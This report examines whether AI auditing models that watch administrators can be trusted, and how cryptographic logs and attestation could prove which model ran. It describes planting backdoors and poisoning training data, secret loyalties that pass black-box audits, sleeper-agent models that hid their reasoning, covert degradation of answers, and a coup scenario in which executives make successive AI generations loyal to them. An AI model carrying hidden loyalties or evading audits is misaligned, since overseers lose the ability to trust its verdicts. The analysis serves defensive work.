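An accidental blind spot can have the same symptoms as a backdoor or a loyalty. The company needs better training data if the cause was accidental, but if someone put it there, the company needs to find out who. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model had learned who made it. An auditing model could conceivably be lenient toward its company's founder in the same way, without anyone having arranged it.

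### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can hide some backdoors from every efficient test. Their example is a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get whatever decision it wants on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount. The bank finds nothing wrong when it tests the model on ordinary applications, because the model works well on every application the firm has not altered.

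One version of the proof covers a tester who can send the model as many inputs as they like but cannot look inside it. It applies to any model that sorts inputs into categories, including an auditing model that answers "suspicious" or "benign." The proof relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. To find even one input on which the honest and altered models disagree, the tester would in effect have to forge a signature, which cryptographers assume no efficient program can do. Seeing some altered inputs does not help the tester create new ones.

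A stronger version gives the tester everything, including the weights, the training data and the random numbers the trainer says it used. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with those random numbers. Detecting this would require solving mathematical problems that researchers believe are intractable. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved this version only for two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. Someone who can examine a language model's weights might therefore still be able to find any backdoor in it.

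Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume it may have a backdoor. They also discuss ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The trainer could prove that it ran the agreed procedure with fair random numbers, though this takes much more computation than the training itself. Or the user could add random noise to each input to disrupt the attacker's small changes. Noise seems a poor fit for access logs, since changing one character of a command can change what it does.

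Ordinary testing can miss a hidden behavior even if it doesn't rely on cryptography. Suppose an auditing model ignores every session that contains a certain string of eight random letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a company that tried a million a day would take about 286 years on average to find the right one.

### How much poisoned data it takes

People can add a backdoor to a model by poisoning its training data, which means slipping in examples that teach the unwanted behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that larger models needed about as many of these examples as smaller ones, even though they learned from more text. The team trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned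 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

That is too little poisoned data for spot checks to find. If the other documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest models were trained on roughly 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

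The result is limited because models with 13 billion weights are small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a cruder behaviour than ignoring one person's thefts. In a related test, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. But when they poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular job, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

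Fine-tuning matters more than pretraining for an auditing model, because a company might well fine-tune one on its own past cases. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, note that outsiders can poison public pretraining text but usually cannot reach fine-tuning data, which mostly comes from private sources. Insiders can reach it, and they can also study the filters meant to catch bad examples. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check fine-tuning data less carefully than pretraining data, because they worry more about outsiders than about insiders.

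The closest experiment to a test of an auditing model used safety classifiers of the kind that Anthropic's contractor platforms had lacked. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) concluded that an insider with access to such a classifier's training data could probably give it a blind spot without testers noticing. They tested the classifiers with fixed sets of attacks, so human testers who adapt their attacks might have noticed a weakness. They recommend that AI companies restrict access to the training data.

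### Screening the data

If the weights are unreadable, a company could check the training data instead, which works in some cases. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to be secretly loyal to a particular politician, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying samples of the training conversations were. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations that received the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three that received the highest rating was, and even one might be enough to start an investigation.

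Those conversations encouraged users to commit extreme acts, including political violence, so they were fairly easy to spot. A poisoned example for an auditing model could be an ordinary log entry with the wrong verdict. To notice it, the screener would have to judge the case correctly, which is the same hard task the auditing model is learning.

Other poisoned data looks harmless even to a screener that has been told what to look for. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

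A company might also test a suspicious batch of data by training a small model on it and checking how the model behaves. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can miss behavior that appears when the batch is mixed with other data. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. But a third copy, trained on these lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users, answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for anyone else.

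According to the researchers, a model trained only on the poisoned lists cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of the task, because every list has both. The ordinary lists have the task without the name, so a model trained on both sets learns that the name is what matters. The researchers saw a weaker version of the effect with harmful behaviour, in an experiment where some training examples showed a model gaming its grading under an instruction that invited it to. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the same instruction, about as often as a model without this training. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate to 15.7% but did not change it under a normal instruction.

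Clarke and colleagues worked with small models, and the effect needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Still, a company that approved each batch of training data separately could approve two batches that were harmless alone and harmful together. Testing a model trained on the full mixture would be safer, but testers would still have to think of trying the name Michael.

Another approach is to trace bad behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares examples by how they would change a model rather than by what they appear to be about, and reports processing a training set of 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end AI chips. The method looks for examples that damage a model's safety in general, so it might miss those that teach the model to make an exception for one administrator. It also requires the training data, which outside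 auditors seldom get.

### Finding a hidden aim

In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to find it. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, who write on AI policy, report that auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data. A team that could only question the model failed, and most outside auditors have no more access than that.

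Lamerton and Roger found much the same with their loyal models of three sizes. The models favoured the politician about 70% of the time in situations meant to trigger the loyalty, and otherwise behaved almost exactly like the originals. The researchers tried five ways of uncovering the loyalty through conversation, including asking about it. All five failed every time unless the auditor had the politician's name, even when the auditor knew what kind of situation triggered the loyalty. Having the name raised the success rate to between 0% and 17%, depending on the method and the model.

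The study tested only what auditors can learn by talking to a model. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which fairly simple measurements of a model's internal activity detected backdoors, but nobody knows whether such measurements would work on a model trained to hide them. The study also used small samples, with 30 answers for each method and model.

A company that suspects its auditing model of favouritism has one advantage over these auditors, a list of the people who might benefit. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* makes a similar point about the most advanced models. It estimates that there are about 25 high-priority suspects, or 500 to 2,000 if all technical insiders are included. The company with 500 administrators could stage 20 thefts under each name, for 10,000 cases in all. The auditor would flag about 18 of the 20 thefts under most names and none under its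 favourite's. Even if the favouritism worked only 70% of the time, the auditor would flag only about five of the thefts under the favourite's name. At the earlier price for Claude Haiku 5.5, the test would cost about $14.

This test is far more efficient than staging thefts at random, but it would miss a model that protects its favourite only when the logs also contain a secret phrase. It would also miss one that recognises staged logs and behaves well on them.

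Crude backdoors may be detectable. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes simple ones that shifted scores on a truthfulness test by between −7.5 and +10 points but hardly changed scores on three other tests. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) investigates whether a mismatch between a classifier's verdict and its stated reasons could be another sign. If an auditing model cited four alarming log entries and then concluded "benign", its verdict would warrant review. But in a system like Canale's, a confident "benign" verdict closes the case, so someone would have to check closed cases too.

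Removing a backdoor without finding it is also unreliable. Dillingham and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment with models that wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to train out this behavior failed and taught the models to hide their reasoning.

### The argument that leaders are the likeliest source

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. They think the person most likely to create a secret loyalty, and benefit from it, is an executive at a leading AI company. Executives have great power over their companies and may be able to demand unrestricted, unmonitored use of the best models. As AI takes over building AI, they will also need fewer people to help them.

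Davidson and his co-authors imagine a chief executive who has replaced most of the research staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation then passes this loyalty on to the one it helps build, until loyal systems are working in places such as the military. Outside auditors might miss this because their own AI is weaker, or because the company does not let them see the weights and training data.

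Banerjee and Aarne, by contrast, consider foreign governments the most likely attackers, because they have money, skill and a record of similar operations. They rate insiders as moderately likely. They agree that executives face weaker checks than other insiders, since senior people can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

The person most likely to tamper with an auditing model's training may be someone less senior than the chief executive. A chief executive who wants to avoid being audited has easier options, such as ordering someone to disable the model. An engineer who plans to steal data can't give that order, but may be able to edit the training examples.

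### Reasons for doubt

Nobody has publicly identified a leading AI model with a deliberate secret loyalty. This is some evidence that none exists, since a disgruntled colleague could reveal the secret even if testing missed it. But the lack of findings from testing is weak evidence, because question-based audits have done badly on models that researchers knew were secretly loyal. Data poisoning has occurred outside the laboratory at least once. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that, according to Banerjee and Aarne, later let users bypass the safeguards of DeepSeek R1.

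A second reason for doubt is that many people work on a major model, and an attacker would have to deceive or recruit several of them. Forethought conceded in April 2025 that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult, because it took so much technical work. This objection is getting weaker as AI does more of that work. The creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reported that AI wrote every line of code he contributed in December 2025. The objection is weaker still for an auditing model that a company fine-tunes for itself, because perhaps two or three people prepare the training examples and no one else at the company has a reason to look at those examples.

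Current models may also be too weak to act on a loyalty. In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged that models lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme on someone's behalf, though they expected this could change soon. Models have improved a good deal since then. But an auditing model only has to return "benign" for one person, which requires no scheming and is probably much easier to teach. Lamerton and Roger's models needed about 60,000 training conversations to reach a 70% success rate, while a simple backdoor that gives a fixed response to a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples.

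An attacker may not get exactly the behaviour they wanted. In one simpler version of Lamerton and Roger's model, the loyalty spread to other politicians in 19 of 100 tests. An auditing model trained to protect one engineer might start clearing the whole team, and somebody might notice. Later training could also erase the blind spot, so the attacker might have to add it again after every update.

### When staff train the model that audits them

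How much this matters depends on where a company gets its auditing model. If a bank buys a general-purpose model and gives it written instructions, the bank's administrators took no part in training it. The developer's employees did, but few of them would have a reason to protect the bank's administrators. A more plausible danger is that an employee of the developer builds in a general backdoor, which they could sell to insiders at any customer.

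If the bank fine-tunes the model on its own past cases, the model learns to judge as the people who decided those cases did. An analyst who always gave a friend the benefit of the doubt may have taught the model to do the same, without meaning to tamper with it. If the FBI had trained a model on its security officers' decisions, one officer's dismissal of the report about Leandro Aragoncillo would have been among the training examples.

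The difficulty is greatest at AI companies, where the engineers who train the models are among the people with the most dangerous access and are also the best able to hide something in an auditor. If the company audits them with its own model, they control their auditor. If it also uses related models to write and screen the training data and review the code, one compromised model could approve the next, as with Thompson's disassembler.

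AI auditing of administrators can still work if an earlier, uncorrupted model watches the training of its successor. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that an attacker will probably use AI researchers to do the technical work, and will have to tell them what to do in fairly plain language. Those instructions are human actions recorded in the logs that an auditing model reads, so the earlier model might catch the attempt to corrupt its successor.

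But each new model depends on the last. Suppose, as a guess, that each generation carries a 2% chance that someone adds a loyalty undetected, and that a loyal model always passes the loyalty on. After ten generations, the chance that the current auditor is loyal to someone is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If a check from outside this chain of models caught half the attempts, the chance would be a little under 10%.

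*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that governments get their evaluation tools and the systems they evaluate from different sources, and that AI companies control even executives' access to training. An independent source helps only if the tester has no stake in the result. Dillingham and colleagues point out that the US agencies able to test models for secret loyalties all belong to the executive branch, which has little reason to look for a loyalty to its own officials. An AI company has the same problem if the engineers who train its auditing model also choose who tests it.

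## Technical proof of which auditor ran and what it read

An independent test of the auditing model is of little use if an operator can swap in a different model afterward, or delete log entries before the model reads them. Cryptography can make both kinds of tampering detectable by showing an outsider that nobody has altered the stored log, that a particular model was running with particular instructions, and that the verdicts came from that model. Each proof still requires trusting some person or machine, though it need not be one the administrators control.

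### Hashes and hash chains

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, here called the file's fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one log entry or a model's weights file. Two files could in principle share a fingerprint, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair, so an administrator cannot write a harmless entry that matches the fingerprint of an incriminating one.

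A hash chain mixes the previous entry's fingerprint into each new one, so removing or editing an entry changes every fingerprint after it. If each entry were fingerprinted separately, an administrator could delete an entry and its fingerprint together undetected.

The example below uses the mail engineer's night. Real fingerprints are too long to work with by hand, so these are invented two-digit numbers. The toy rule for combining two of them is to triple the left one, add seven times the right one, and keep the last two digits.

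| Entry | What it records | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:05, engineer requests emergency access | 17 |
| 2 | 02:20, engineer copies the billing file | 42 |
| 3 | 02:41, engineer restarts the mail queue | 58 |
| 4 | 02:50, engineer closes the session | 23 |

The chain combines 17 and 42 to get 45 (3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345, keeping the last two digits), then 45 and 58 to get 41, then 41 and 23 to get 84. If someone edits entry 2 so that its fingerprint becomes 43, the final value becomes 47 instead of 84. Anyone who wrote down 84 can then tell that the log has changed.

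Long chains are slow to check. To confirm that entry 2 belongs to a chain of a billion entries, a checker has to recompute almost a billion fingerprints.

### A Merkle tree with four entries

A Merkle tree solves this by combining fingerprints in pairs. Entries 1 and 2 give 45, as before. Entries 3 and 4 give 35 (3 × 58 + 7 × 23 = 335). Combining 45 and 35 gives 80 (3 × 45 + 7 × 35 = 380), which is the fingerprint of the whole log.

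```
         80
       /    \
     45      35
    /  \    /  \
  17   42  58   23
```

Suppose an outside reviewer has saved the number 80, and an analyst hands her a copy of entry 2. To check whether the copy is genuine, she computes its fingerprint, 42, and asks the log's operator for two others, 17 and 35. She combines 17 and 42 to get 45, then 45 and 35 to get 80, which matches her saved number. This is called an inclusion proof. She needed only two extra fingerprints and never saw the other three entries. If the analyst had edited the copy so that its fingerprint was 43, the reviewer would have got 01 instead of 80.

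Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold, so a proof for a tree of n entries needs about log₂(n) fingerprints. For a billion entries, that is 30 fingerprints, or less than a kilobyte. A year of Siemens's logs, at 6 billion events a day, would need 41.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, give the definition that real systems use, where || means joining two strings together:

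- fingerprint of a single entry d = HASH(0x00 || d)
- fingerprint of a larger tree = HASH(0x01 || left half || right half)

The different prefixes stop anyone from passing off a pair of fingerprints as a log entry. If the number of entries is not a power of two, the left "half" contains the largest power of two smaller than the total. The toy rule is useless for security because a forger would find a matching entry after about a hundred tries. With SHA-256, the forger would need about 2²⁵⁶ tries.

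### Showing that a log has only grown

A log's top fingerprint changes whenever someone adds an entry, so a reviewer cannot tell whether earlier entries were altered just by comparing today's fingerprint with yesterday's. A consistency proof shows that the newer log still contains every entry from the older one, unaltered and in the same order.

Suppose the reviewer saved the top fingerprint at 02:45, when the log had three entries. That fingerprint was 41, which the tree made by combining 45, for the first two entries, with 58, for the third. Five minutes later the log has a fourth entry and its top fingerprint is 80. The operator sends her 45, 58 and 23. She combines 45 and 58 to get 41, which matches the fingerprint she saved. She then combines 58 and 23 to get 35, and combines 45 with 35 to get 80, which matches the new log. Both calculations use the same 45 and 58, so the first three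 entries have not changed. Under Laurie and colleagues' bound, a proof of this kind for a billion entries needs at most 31 fingerprints.

All of this depends on the reviewer having her own copy of the old fingerprint that the administrators cannot overwrite. An administrator who controls the log can edit entry 2 and recompute the whole tree, and the new tree will be consistent with itself. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* therefore advises everyone who relies on a log to store its past fingerprints separately.

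The protection also covers only entries recorded before the machine keeping the log becomes malicious, which Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume may happen at some unknown moment. Those entries remain tamper-evident, but the machine can record anything afterwards. Speed is not much of an obstacle, since their software handled more than 1,750 events a second, or about 150 million a day.

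An operator could also keep two versions of a log, each passing its own consistency proofs, and show one to the reviewer and the other to investigators. The usual defence is to have several outside "witnesses" sign a log's top fingerprint only if it is consistent with the last one they signed. The witnesses do not look at the entries themselves. Anyone who asks for several witnesses' signatures will notice a second version, unless the witnesses are colluding. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 small witness devices run by custodians around the world.

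Witnesses don't need to see a log's contents, so they are suitable for access logs, which companies can't publish. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft standard, proposes that a company keep its log private and send witnesses only the log's size and top fingerprint, at intervals it declares in advance. A missing report would then be a warning. A witness that the company runs does not count as independent.

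Entries added since the last report have no outside protection, so the interval between reports matters. If the company reports every hour on the hour, whoever controls the log has until 03:00 to erase the entry for the billing-file copy made at 02:20, compared with about a minute if it reports every minute. The software that checks the proofs also has to work. Docker's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in one checking program that let a single compromised log count as several when users had asked for confirmation from more than one.

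### Certificate Transparency as a precedent

Web browsers have relied on logs of this kind for years. When someone visits a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a company, called a certificate authority, vouches that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. The response was Certificate Transparency, a system of public Merkle-tree logs run by several independent organisations. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed receipts from at least two logs, and website owners can watch the logs for certificates they did not request. Google's Chrome browser has since tightened its rules, requiring authorities to log all such certificates by June 15, 2026, according to DigiCert, a certificate authority.

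Like an administrator, a certificate authority holds a power that others lack and can misuse it without their noticing. Certificate Transparency lets the people affected see the misuse, but does not prevent it.

The system works largely because browsers refuse unlogged certificates, which gives even a careless authority a reason to log them. An administrator's command, however, normally takes effect whether or not it is recorded. A company could similarly make its servers refuse any command that lacks a receipt from the log. That would help against most administrators, but the people who maintain the servers' software could remove the rule.

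Access logs also get less independent scrutiny. In Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities write the entries and other organisations run the logs. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, points out that newer logs often have one operator doing both jobs, so they need stronger protection against split views. A company's access log is in the same position. It is also private, so outsiders can't check it the way website owners can check certificate logs.

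Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains that an ordinary log cannot prove that a search has returned every matching entry. If an auditing model asks for everything that one administrator did last week, the log store can leave out the worst entry and supply valid inclusion proofs for the rest. The safest remedy is for the auditing system to download the whole log, check its top fingerprint, and run the search itself. The system could then record each verdict in a tamper-evident log, along with the fingerprint of the session that the model read, so that an outsider could find sessions without a verdict.

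### Fingerprints of the model and its instructions

The same tools can identify the auditor. The developer computes the fingerprint of the weights file and signs it with a secret key. The testers who examined the model can add their own signature, and the machine that runs the auditor can reject any weights that lack either signature. A signature shows that someone with the key approved the file, but not that the file is safe or that the right person had the key.

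Public signature logs can help developers discover that a signing key has been stolen. In Sigstore, a service for signing software, each log entry holds an identity, a certificate and a signature. According to Transparency.dev, only the owner of the identity can tell whether a signature is theirs. A developer who never reads their own entries will not notice if someone else signs models in their name.

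A fingerprint of the weights is not enough, because operators can change how a model behaves without touching the file. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Fable would silently give worse answers if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* lists the methods Anthropic named: changes to the prompt, steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal activity to shift its behaviour), and light fine-tuning, which may only add a small set of extra weights. After public criticism, Anthropic switched to openly passing such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. An operator could use the same methods to make an auditing model lenient towards one account.

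The published fingerprint should cover everything that affects a verdict: the weights, any add-on weights, the written instructions, the alert threshold, the list of exempted accounts, and the software that combines them. The company can put these components in a Merkle tree and publish only the top fingerprint. This keeps the components private, while letting a reviewer confirm later that the settings she sees are the ones the company committed to.

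A fingerprint can reveal a short setting. A threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has only 101 possible values, so an administrator could fingerprint all of them and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the setting before fingerprinting it prevents this, as long as the string stays secret.

### Attestation by protected hardware

Publishing a fingerprint does not prove that the machine is running the version it describes. Attestation tries to close that gap with a signed statement from the hardware. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how it works on AMD's server chips, and Intel's equivalent is broadly similar:

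1. When the protected program starts, a small separate processor on the chip computes a fingerprint of its initial state.
2. The chip encrypts the program's memory with a key that the machine's operators never have. If they tamper with the memory, the hardware detects it.
3. The separate processor signs a report that contains the fingerprint, using a key that derives from fuses set in the factory.
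4. An outsider checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the approved one.

The hardware measures only what the program contains when it starts. If the program loads the auditing model's weights and instructions later, the measured code has to check their fingerprints before using them.

This hardware protection would be a large improvement for an auditing system, because even an administrator with complete control of the surrounding software could not read the auditor's memory or alter it unnoticed. The administrator could still switch the auditor off, since the hardware does not guarantee that a program keeps running, but an outsider who expects regular reports would notice if they stopped.

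The approach concentrates trust in the chip's manufacturer. The outsider has to trust that AMD built in no backdoor, keeps its root keys safe, and writes secure firmware for the separate processor. Asad and colleagues note that this has already failed once, when researchers extracted a root secret from first-generation chips, which made it possible to forge reports from those chips.

The outsider also relies on whoever houses the machine. In 2025 researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech broke the latest protections from Intel and AMD by attaching a device to a machine, which let them extract secret keys. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, which depends on the Intel or AMD processor beside them. A large auditing model would probably run on such chips.

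Intel and AMD responded that they had not designed the products to resist attacks requiring physical access. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that such hardware is supposed to protect against physical access. Asad and colleagues are closer to the manufacturers' view and hold that the company hosting the machine is responsible for its physical security. AMD has since added a start-up check against one class of these attacks, and the attestation report shows whether the check ran.

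*TEE Anchor* (2026) reasonably argues that such attacks are harder in a tightly guarded data centre, such as a cloud provider's. This is reassuring for a bank that rents its machines there, because the bank's own administrators cannot get near them. It is much less reassuring for a company that audits the people who run its own data centre, since they may have keys to the room, a good reason to open the machine, and control over the cameras. Such a company would do better to put the auditor in a building that those staff cannot enter, although the staff of that building would then need watching.

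Anthropic and the security company Irregular have published a white paper on running AI models inside protected hardware to prevent theft of model weights and keep users' data private. A company could use the same design to protect an auditing model from the people it audits.

### Rerunning a sample of verdicts

Another way to check a verdict is to rerun the same model on the same log entries on a separate machine and compare the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this to catch an attacker who hides stolen weights inside a model's ordinary answers. One server logs every input and output, along with the model version, the code version and the random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices). An isolated server reruns a random sample, and the security team investigates any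 large differences.

Rerunning a model often gives slightly different results, even when the rerun is honest. Computers round off numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and the order depends on how busy the machine is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always picking its most likely next word, and produced 80 different answers.

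They solve this by comparing the answers one token at a time. The checker gives the model the original input and the reported answer, and uses the same random seed to work out which token the model would have chosen at each position. The difference is zero if the tokens match; otherwise, it is how far the reported token's score fell below that of the checker's choice. Rounding occasionally causes small gaps, while a different model or altered settings produce larger or more frequent ones. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method needed about 300 tokens of output to reliably detect that an operator had substituted a compressed version of the model. Checking is several times faster than writing the answer because the model can process the whole text at once.

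A method that detects systematic changes in a few hundred tokens may be less able to detect a single altered verdict. If the model strongly favoured "malicious" and an operator changed the answer to "benign", the change would probably be obvious. But if the model rated the two answers almost equally likely, rounding errors could have produced the same change, and the operator could plausibly blame them.

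As with sampled logs, a small sample of reruns would probably miss a single altered verdict. The company could instead rerun every audit of administrators' sessions, which would double the earlier estimate of $1,350 for the small model.

A company can do the reruns itself only if it has the weights. If it uses an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, it can give them to an independent checker. If it rents a model such as Claude, it has to rely on the developer to do the reruns.

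Rinberg and colleagues state that their system assumes the checking server is honest, the log of inputs and outputs is tamper-evident, and attackers cannot predict or influence which answers the server will check. In an auditing system, the team that operates the auditor should therefore not also run the checking server. Reruns can also catch accidental faults. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A similar bug in an auditing model might lower its recall without producing such obvious errors.

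### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

To rerun an audit, the checker needs the model's weights, which a developer may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the private numbers used in it. For an auditing model, the proof would show that the model with a certain fingerprint, given a log session with a certain fingerprint, produced the verdict "benign". The checker has to trust the mathematics and the checking software, but not the operator or its hardware.

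*NanoZK* (2026) shows how this can work on a language model, which processes text through a series of layers. The operator publishes a fingerprint of the numbers that pass from each layer to the next and produces a separate proof that each layer did its calculation correctly. The checker verifies each proof, confirms that each layer's output is the next layer's input, and compares the fingerprint of the weights with the model's announced identity. Several machines can work on different layers at the same time.

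Producing the proofs is slow, and in late 2025 Karvonen and colleagues considered them impractical for everyday use. Three studies from 2026 give more recent times: *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, which tested small, old models on ordinary processors; *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*; and *zkLLMPoT*. The times are not directly comparable because the studies used different equipment and the *zkLLMPoT* figures count only the operations its proof covers.

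| Model | Length of text | Time to produce a proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens | 104 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Llama-2-7B | One complete run | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Four models with 1 to 2 billion weights | 512 tokens | 41–59 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
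| Model with 13 billion weights | 512 tokens | 131 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |

An administrator's session in the earlier cost estimate was 12,000 tokens long, about 23 times the length of the texts in the last two rows. If proof time grew only in proportion to length, one proof for the 13-billion-weight model would take about 51 minutes, and proving a million sessions would take a single machine 97 years. This estimate is optimistic because the slowest part of the proof compares every token with every other, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work in that part. Leading models are also probably much larger than 13 billion weights.

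A company could still use such proofs for only some cases. If the operators have already published fingerprints of the model, the sessions and the verdicts, an outside reviewer could choose 100 closed cases at random and demand a proof for each. On the same optimistic assumption, generating the proofs would take about 85 hours of machine time. The operators could not prepare because they would not know which cases the reviewer would choose.

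Faster methods give up some certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI* tests one in which the operator puts the intermediate steps of the model's calculation into a Merkle tree and reveals only some of them. Fingerprinting the steps took about 6 milliseconds, and checking took 12. The proof was about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for the full zero-knowledge proof, and it reveals some of the weights. Because the checker sees only part of the calculation, a small alteration elsewhere might go undetected.

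### Anthropic's inference verification

Anthropic has the most relevant project among AI companies. On October 19, 2026, it reported building a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. The prototype runs on production inference, meaning the models' real work. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic so its systems can detect text that has changed in transit between machines. The signing has caught one fault, which Anthropic describes as extremely rare and benign.

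The project was originally called "provable inference". Anthropic now calls it "inference verification", because it wants high assurance that the text is genuine and thinks several methods besides formal proof can provide it. That seems sensible given how much computation zero-knowledge proofs require. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers on rerunning outputs, though the prototype may use another method.

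Catching a real fault is modest evidence that the signing works. It doesn't show much about whether the system would withstand a skilled employee, who might be able to obtain a signing key or change the list of approved weights. If Anthropic used Claude for its planned "eyes on everything" monitoring, inference verification could help show that the approved Claude had produced the verdicts. At present, Anthropic's own staff would do the checking.

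### Missing entries, approved models and unread alerts

An administrator who turns off recording before copying a file leaves no record of the copying to fingerprint. Mih acknowledges that a witnessed log cannot show that its entries are true, that the company recorded everything, or that there is no second log. Comparing the log with the login service's session count would reveal some gaps, but it would not detect an administrator who takes away a backup disk.

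These checks do not detect a blind spot that someone trained into the model before the testers signed it. The model would still have a valid signature, pass attestation and return the same lenient verdict on every rerun. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm only that the model calculated that verdict correctly.

An accurate entry in a reliable log is useful only if someone responds to it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had entered the wrong address during internal tests. The certificates appeared in the public logs, as they should have. Cloudflare took 18 months to notice them, even though it helps run those logs and alerts its customers to this kind of problem.

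Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons the company missed the certificates. Its system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. It had too many certificates to review by hand and had not built good enough filters. The alerts were also so noisy that it had not turned them on for all its domains. When outsiders reported the certificates in September 2025, staff misjudged the first two reports, and the company responded only after a message to a public mailing list. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

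Cloudflare's customers had much the same trouble with noise. Yang and Nakarikanti, in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, quote one who stopped reading the alerts and then turned them off for every site. Most of the alerts were about Cloudflare's own routine renewals. The company, which monitors more than 650,000 customer domains, now suppresses an alert if the certificate's public key matches one in its own records. This should make the remaining alerts much more useful. But if a Cloudflare employee improperly ordered a certificate through the company's normal system, its key would presumably also match, and the customer would not get an alert.

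## Planted test events and second auditors

Cloudflare could have found the gap in its certificate alerts much sooner by arranging for a suspicious certificate for 1.1.1.1 and waiting to see whether anyone noticed. An outsider can test an auditing system the same way with a planted test event, a suspicious action staged to check whether the system detects it and delivers the alert. The tester knows what was planted and can see whether the alert arrives, so they don't need to inspect the model or trust the people who run it. Rahman's restaurant owner did the same when she took money from her own till.

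A test might run like this:

1. The tester writes a plan, for example that a certain administrator will copy a fake customer database at 03:10 on Thursday. The tester gives a fingerprint of the plan to someone outside the company.
2. The administrator, who has agreed to help, copies the database with ordinary tools and offers a plausible excuse.
3. The auditing system's operators and analysts treat the event like any other.
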